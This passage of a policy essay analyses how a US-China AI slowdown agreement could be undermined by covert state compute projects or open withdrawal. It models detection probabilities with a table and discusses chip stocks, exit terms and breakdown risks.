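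The essay labels the first column of percentages as the share defended, but its totals are correct only if the column shows the share that leaks. For full publication, the leak is 0.5 × 67% + 0.5 × 10% = 38%. This assumes that algorithms and data supply half of progress. If they supplied 80%, the leak would be about 56%.

Critics in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario take this worry further. One expects researchers to find a fundamentally more efficient learning method, which they would publish under Plan A. The scenario acknowledges that covert projects would get such a method immediately, but argues that regulators would steer companies toward improvements that are hard to copy. Another critic doubts that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by more than half, because they would be understaffed and would have to settle each dispute with foreign governments. According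 to a participant, Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the scenario, has accepted that Plan A must slow progress mostly through regulation, and that publication alone would not remove the incentive to innovate. The decade therefore depends on how well regulators can do this.

The low chance of success may not deter a state from cheating either. A reader on the AI Futures Project's blog argues that slowing America could be a goal in itself, so China might gain from signing an agreement and running a covert project even if the project failed. This is persuasive as long as the project stays secret, but discovery would probably end the agreement and free the United States to race again with far more chips.

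The scenario's model is uncertain. Thomas Larsen's *Plan A*, a list of research suggestions published the day after the scenario, calls for work on lie detectors and on AI auditors that can examine private records without revealing them, both of which might expose covert projects later on. The scenario's confident prediction that no covert project would survive to 2040 rests partly on these technologies, though it estimates that a project of 500,000 H100e would probably be discovered without them. Neither technology is ready to use, and Larsen acknowledges that lie detectors could be dangerous in the hands of a single government.

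The essay's author estimates an overall risk of around 20% that a covert project overtakes the deal within ten years, or comes close enough to force the other side to respond. That is at least twice the figure for the scenario's specific story. Neither figure is a measurement, and the gap between them fairly indicates how uncertain the estimate is.

### The chance of staying hidden

If satellite images, informants and chip records each have an independent 10% chance of exposing a secret project in any year, the chance that all three miss it is 73% over one year (0.9³) and 39% over three years (0.9⁹). Half of such projects would be exposed within about 26 months. MIRI uses this kind of reasoning to argue that several methods together make secrecy highly unlikely.

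The channels are rarely independent, and the answer changes a good deal with how they are linked.

| How the channels relate | Hidden after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 73% | 39% | 21% |
| All three depend on the same tip | 90% | 73% | 59% |
| The state is equally likely to be good at secrecy (2% per channel a year) or bad at it (18%) | 75% | 50% | 39% |
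| Independent, but governments act only when two channels agree | 97% | 82% | 63% |
| The same, but a first clue triples the yearly chance for the other two | 92% | 60% | 35% |

In the second row, an informant has to talk before analysts know where to point a satellite or inspectors know whose chip records to check, so three channels are no more likely to find the project than one. In the third row, the average chance of detection per channel is still 10%, but a state that trains its guards well, limits what each worker knows and disguises its buildings lowers the chance for all three channels at once. A project still hidden after three years is therefore probably one of the well-hidden ones, so the chance of finding it falls from 25% in the first year to 12% in the fourth.

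The last two rows show that the response to a clue matters as much as the clue. Governments that have been wrong before may want confirmation before they accuse anyone, and waiting for it more than doubles the chance that a project lasts three years. Searching hard after the first clue reverses about half of that increase, so here the link between channels helps the verifier.

Nobody has measured the 10% figure used in the example. Past treaty violations took a median of five years to detect, which corresponds to a detection rate of about 13% a year for all channels together, half the example's combined rate. At 13%, a project would have a 66% chance of going undetected for three years. A participant in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario thinks espionage has a better than 70% chance of finding a covert project. Reaching a 70% chance of detection would take almost four years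 at the example's combined rate and almost nine at the historical one.

A covert project risks detection from the first purchase, well before any training. If a state started constructing a building for 100,000 H100e after the agreement took effect and needed two years to complete it, the independent detection channels would leave it a 53% chance of finishing undetected. A state that had prepared the building beforehand would avoid most of this risk. The same participant suggests that hidden chips would mostly fail after about five years. But the American supercomputing center that replaced 0.45% of its chips a year would have lost only about 2% in that time, so a covert project would be more likely to suffer from outdated chips than from broken ones.

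### Hiding compared with leaving openly

A state can also give up on secrecy, leave the agreement and use every chip on its territory. China's 2 million H100e could perform about 7 × 10^27 FLOP, the likely size of today's largest training runs, in less than four months. A hidden stock of 100,000 H100e would take more than six years with the same methods.

Everyone would notice if a state openly withdrew from the agreement. The five largest American owners held about seven times as much compute as China at the end of 2025, so if both sides returned to racing, China would start behind. Open withdrawal therefore suits the side with more chips, and the side with fewer has more reason to hide compute. A state could also use a small hidden stock to develop better methods, then leave the agreement and run them on all its declared chips.

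The essay considers breakdown a larger danger than covert projects. It cites a colleague's estimate of about a 50% chance that an international slowdown would collapse or seriously degrade within ten years, compared with the 20% for covert projects, and rates the two outcomes as about equally bad. Astral Codex Ten cites precedents from arms control. The American-Russian limits on long-range nuclear weapons lasted for decades but expired in 2026, while the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

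Plan A makes a breakdown more dangerous in one respect, because it lets companies keep adding chips during the slowdown. The researcher Tom Davidson calls these chips "dry tinder" because governments could quickly turn them to the forbidden research if the rules collapsed. The essay accepts the criticism and proposes that each side build its new data centers near the other's territory, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Neither side could defend its sites in a crisis, so each would destroy its own before the other could seize them, and both would fall back on smaller reserves agreed in advance. Neither government seems likely to accept this, and the essay warns that sites in other places might lead to a war over them.

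The opposite approach is to scrap chips and the factories that make them. The participant who trusts espionage favors this and estimates that rebuilding would take 10 to 20 years, which would slow open withdrawal and give diplomats time to repair the agreement. One of the scenario's authors replied that a hidden 100,000 chips would give little advantage under Plan A but might matter a lot after a shutdown. Leaving fewer chips in use therefore makes an agreement less vulnerable to open withdrawal but more vulnerable to hidden chips.

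The danger of withdrawal depends partly on the exit terms. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires a departing member to give three months' notice. In three months, China's 2 million H100e could perform about 5.5 × 10^27 FLOP, most of the compute needed for a training run at today's largest scale. An AI agreement with the same clause would therefore also have to keep a departing member's chips switched off, with inspectors present, until the notice period ended.
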